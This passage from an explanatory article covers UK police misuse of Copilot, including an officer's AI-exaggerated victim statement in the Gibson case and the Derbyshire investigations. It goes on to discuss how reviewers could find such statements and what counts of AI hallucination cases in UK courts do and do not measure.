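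Even then, the conviction might be safe. Juries don't normally see the summary that police send to prosecutors, and in rape trials they often watch a recording of the complainant's police interview, which a chatbot can't have rewritten. The review should probably look hardest at defendants who pleaded guilty after seeing an exaggerated account of the evidence, and at cases where a summary left out something that would have helped the defence. Trials where the detective was an important witness would also need attention, because proof that he manipulated documents in one case would damage his credibility in the others.

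An offender who wants to rely on any of this has to apply to the Court of Appeal, and in an older case he will need an extension of the usual 28-day limit. His application also depends on the CPS's contact with defence teams, because he has no other obvious way to learn what a detective typed into a chatbot.

The force had made no arrests by 15 June. No arrest, charge or reopened conviction appears to have become public between then and early December.

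The Derbyshire officer could be the officer in *Gibson*, but the link is unconfirmed. In both cases the officer was no longer on frontline duties and was under investigation over several cases, and both investigations involve AI-written statements designed to have the greatest possible impact. Police Professional also described the Derbyshire investigation as apparently the first of its kind in UK criminal justice, which makes a coincidence somewhat less likely. However, Gibson's offences were not sexual, although the Derbyshire detective had worked on other types of crime as well as rape. Two officers with access to the same program could also easily have misused it in the same way.

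### The IOPC's investigation of a Derbyshire detective

The IOPC is separately investigating a senior Derbyshire detective over alleged gross misconduct, in a case that became public in October 2026. Derbyshire Police referred the matter voluntarily on 23 June, after an internal review of the detective's AI use, and the IOPC began its investigation in August, TechSpot reports. The detective allegedly used Copilot to formulate policy decisions, assess and manage risk, and justify decisions during criminal investigations. The detective also allegedly entered sensitive operational and personal information into the program.

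"Policy decisions" here probably means a senior investigator's choices about how to run a case. Detectives write down these choices and their reasons so that a court or a later reviewer can see why they pursued one suspect and ruled out another. If Copilot wrote the reasons, the record would no longer be good evidence of what the detective was thinking.

Emily Barry, the IOPC's director of engagement, called the allegations "serious" and said it was right to investigate them "thoroughly and independently". The detective has received a gross misconduct notice, which means the alleged conduct could justify dismissal if proven. The IOPC has made no finding.

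It is unclear whether the two Derbyshire investigations concern different people. 0dev's *Senior UK Police Detective Investigated for Using AI to Maintain Case Records*, an anonymous online summary, describes two officers in the same department but is too weak a source to settle the question. The allegations do differ, since the criminal investigation is about material that officers send to prosecutors and courts, while the IOPC's is about how a detective made and recorded decisions. The force made its referral ten days after the Press Association's report on the criminal investigation, so it may have been checking for other misuse by then.

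Derbyshire police had approved Copilot in May 2025 for tasks such as drafting reports and summarising information, on condition that officers did not enter operational, sensitive or personal data. The approval and the condition seem hard to reconcile, since almost all police reports contain operational or personal information. Officers who took the condition seriously would have had little use for Copilot, and others may have come to disregard it.

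Still, an officer would clearly have broken the condition by uploading a victim's interview, whatever he then asked Copilot to do.

Neither investigation seems to have discouraged the county from using AI. In September, three months after the criminal investigation became public, the police commissioner said the force had "no choice" but to use it, as Bisknell reported.

### PoliceAI and the pause on court documents

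The national response has come mainly from PoliceAI, a centre that the National Police Chiefs' Council set up to oversee how forces in England and Wales adopt AI. It launched on 10 June 2026, three days before the Press Association's report on Derbyshire. Its interim director, Alex Murray, said at the launch that police must keep pace with crime by "adopting AI responsibly".

Some forces had apparently been adopting AI too quickly. Two days before the launch, IBTimes UK's *UK Police Were Found Using AI in Court Statements* (2026) reported that police in England and Wales had paused their use of AI in court statements because of concerns about accuracy. That wording suggests a nationwide pause, but two other accounts describe a narrower one, which is more likely to be right. Police Professional reports Murray saying that several forces had been told not to draft statements and similar documents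 with AI, while Irish Legal News reports that he asked some forces to pause until safeguards are ready. Whether it was an order or a request may not matter much in practice, because the chiefs' council coordinates forces and each chief constable runs their own.

Murray also said he did not know of any prosecution that had collapsed because of AI misuse. That is limited reassurance, because the prosecution in *Gibson* did not collapse either. The sentence stood, but the judge had still been given a statement in the victim's name that reflected a police officer's idea of what would be moving.

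The pause was a response to unreliable software, which was only part of the problem in *Gibson*. Software that made no factual mistakes could still have followed the officer's instruction to get the highest sentence, and if the statement had been better written, the judge might not have noticed. Safeguards therefore need to cover officers' instructions as well as software errors.

West Midlands Police had already made an accidental error with Copilot, which generated false references to crowd trouble. The force used them to justify banning fans of the Israeli football club Maccabi Tel Aviv from a match. The episode contributed to Chief Constable Craig Guildford's decision in January to retire early, according to Police Professional. The error was serious, but anyone could have caught it by looking up the supposed incidents. The officer in *Gibson* asked Copilot for exaggeration and got it,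 and a victim's level of fear can't be checked in the same way.

Most formal rules are more general than the pause. AI Justice Atlas' *United Kingdom* notes that law enforcement agencies have published principles for using AI in policing, and that older laws may also limit its use. One is the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984, which lets a judge exclude prosecution evidence that would make proceedings unfair. Data protection law restricts what an officer may do with a victim's interview. None of these laws was written for Copilot, and the ban in *Gibson* covers witness statements much more directly.

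More detailed guidance may draw on the Derbyshire case. The force told PoliceAI about its criminal investigation and promised to share any lessons once it is complete. That is sensible, but the investigation could take years, and other officers will be writing statements in the meantime. PoliceAI could use the facts in *Gibson* now, since the Court of Appeal has already established them.

### How to find a statement like Gibson's

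A prosecutor reviewing an officer's old cases would probably start by reading the statements. Overwritten prose stands out, as it seems to have done for the judge who sentenced Gibson. But checking the style won't catch exaggeration in plain prose, and an officer who has read about *Gibson* can tell Copilot to write plainly and include some hesitation. Such checks will also throw suspicion on victims who write well.

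Style is more informative across several cases than in one. If the victims in six unrelated cases all say they feel like prisoners in their own homes, and the same officer took their statements, the reviewer has a good reason to look further. The officer may have written them all without AI, but they would still not be in the victims' own words.

The next step is to compare each statement with the interview, line by line. This catches invented facts and wording stronger than the victim's, whether a person or an AI tool added them. It can show that part of a statement is supported, as it did when the Court of Appeal found that the victim had mentioned the balaclava and her fear in her interview. The reviewer also needs to check the interview against the statement to find any reassuring details the officer left out.

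The comparison is less useful if the victim described the later effects of the crime in an unrecorded phone call. A sentence missing from the interview may then be genuine, but only she can confirm it. Asking a rape victim, years later, whether she really said she couldn't sleep is a lot to put her through, so reviewers should check the police's own records first.

The prompt is the most useful record because it is the best evidence of what the officer was trying to do. Courts can examine such records. Bot Mutiny's *England and Wales Courts* (2026) describes a case in which a junior solicitor took an invented quotation from a fictitious statute. Mark Mullen, a senior insolvency judge, went through the chat logs and found that the AI tool had produced "nonsense".

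A prompt will survive only if the officer used an account that keeps a history and nobody has deleted that history. If he typed the interview into a chatbot on his own phone, the force's systems may contain no trace of it. Reviewers also need the whole conversation, because he could have asked for the exaggeration in several small steps ("a bit stronger", "more about the knife"), none of which looks very bad alone.

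An audit log records who used a program and when, and perhaps which files they opened, but unlike the prompt history, it may not contain what they typed. It mainly helps reviewers decide where to look. If an officer opened a victim's transcript in Copilot twenty minutes before saving her VPS, that case should be among the first reviewed, although he may only have wanted the spelling corrected. Investigators in the IOPC's Derbyshire case will examine the detective's Copilot use from May 2025 to June 2026, which would be very hard to reconstruct without logs or saved prompts.

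The defence would normally learn about a prompt through disclosure, in which police give prosecutors a list of relevant material they don't plan to use as evidence. In a smaller case, the investigating officer may also compile the list, and an officer who asked Copilot for a victim statement that would make a judge weep is unlikely to include that prompt. Disclosure works much better after a force has checked its own logs, because someone other than the officer then knows the prompt exists.

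Defence lawyers can ask the prosecution, without waiting for the list, whether anyone used AI to prepare the VPS, and if so, request the prompts and drafts. An officer who leaves an awkward document off a list can later call it an oversight, but a false answer to a direct question is much harder to explain. Judges can ask as well. Guidance from October 2025 advises them to ask what checks someone made if a chatbot seems to have helped prepare submissions or other documents, according to Solicitors Journal's *AI and the evolving risks to justice*. With a VPS, it would be worth also asking where the words came from.

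Software that claims to recognise AI-written text provides weak evidence. It estimates how closely a text resembles the output of language models. An officer's formulaic prose can resemble that output too, and a little editing can hide the signs in text that a model did write. *Ministers Reject Ban on AI Deepfakes of Politicians* (Mortimer, 2026) reports that ministers rejected the ban on the ground that there is no reliable way to tell what is real. They were referring to AI content in general, and written statements are if anything harder to check, because a page of text contains much less information than a video.

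False alarms are a particular problem when few statements are AI-written. Suppose, with invented numbers, that AI wrote 20 out of 1,000 statements. A detector catches 18 of the 20 but also flags 5% of the other 980, which is 49 statements. Nearly three quarters of the 67 flagged statements were therefore not written by AI. If the detector wrongly flags only 0.5%, it produces about five false alarms alongside the 18 correct results, which is good enough to help a reviewer decide what to check first but not to accuse an officer.

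Even a perfect detector would show only that software wrote the text. It would flag a faithful AI-written summary as well as the statement in *Gibson*, and it would miss a statement that an officer had exaggerated without using AI.

### What the counts of AI cases measure

The Bureau of Investigative Journalism found at least 25 court cases in England and Wales in 2026 with undisclosed AI use or other problems with AI tools. It searched published judgments and shared the results with the Guardian, which reported them on 26 November, according to Bot Mutiny. The cases include *Gibson* and others in which the problem was invented case law or statutes. In a $21 million dispute between two Nigerian oil companies, for example, a barrister relied on a ruling that an AI had invented and attributed to a senior judge.

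Prosecutors have made the same kind of mistake. In November it emerged that a CPS lawyer had cited a precedent that does not exist. That case is unrelated to the Derbyshire review, but it is a little awkward for the CPS, which has to check a detective's AI use.

The barrister Matthew Lee keeps a larger tracker of AI "hallucinations" (material that an AI tool has made up) and false citations across the United Kingdom. When he wrote about his first such case in February 2025, he knew of only two or three. The tracker had 76 entries on 3 September, when he published *76 UK Cases of AI Hallucinated/False Citations* (2026), and had reached 100 by 28 October, when he published *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (2026).

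The tracker is larger partly because it covers Scotland as well as England and Wales, goes back before 2026, and includes suspected and disputed errors alongside confirmed ones. Lee warns that an entry does not establish that anyone used AI or acted dishonestly, and that the entries may not all be separate judgments. Even so, he added 24 entries in eight weeks, which suggests that the Bureau's count of "at least 25" for most of a year is well below the true number of cases with AI problems.

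Neither total helps much in estimating how many police officers have done what the officer in Gibson's case did. In Lee's provisional figures, 24% of the entries come from the Employment Tribunal, 21% from the First-tier Tribunal, 17% from the High Court and 16% from the Upper Tribunal. His breakdown lists none from the Crown Court, where judges sentence most serious offenders. About 64% of the entries involve people or companies without a lawyer and 18% involve lawyers or their firms, but there is no category for police officers.

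This pattern reflects which cases are easy to find. Anyone with access to a legal database can check whether a cited case exists, and judges often mention fake citations in written decisions. Sentencing judges, however, usually give their reasons aloud, and few of those reasons are published as judgments. The Bureau's search of judgments would have missed *Gibson* if Gibson had not applied to appeal or if no one had found the prompt. Charlotin's worldwide database, the largest collection, had reached 1,312 cases at one count, but he states that it does not track all use of AI in court filings.

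Disciplinary records don't show how many other cases are affected. Dorset Police searched for cases of officers or staff misusing AI at work between January 2023 and May 2026 and found no disciplinary proceedings. That could mean that nobody in the force misused AI, or that nobody checked. Derbyshire's referral to the IOPC followed an internal review, so a force that reviews its Copilot use may appear to have more misuse than one that doesn't.

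The number of affected cases is unknown, but police could estimate it by picking 300 recent victim personal statements at random and comparing each with the interview and the officer's Copilot records. At an hour per statement, this would take one person about two months. If police found no problems, they could be about 95% confident that fewer than 1% of recent statements had a problem that these checks would detect. The checks would miss an officer who used his own phone and exaggerated carefully, but prosecutors would learn far more from them than from another search of published judgments.
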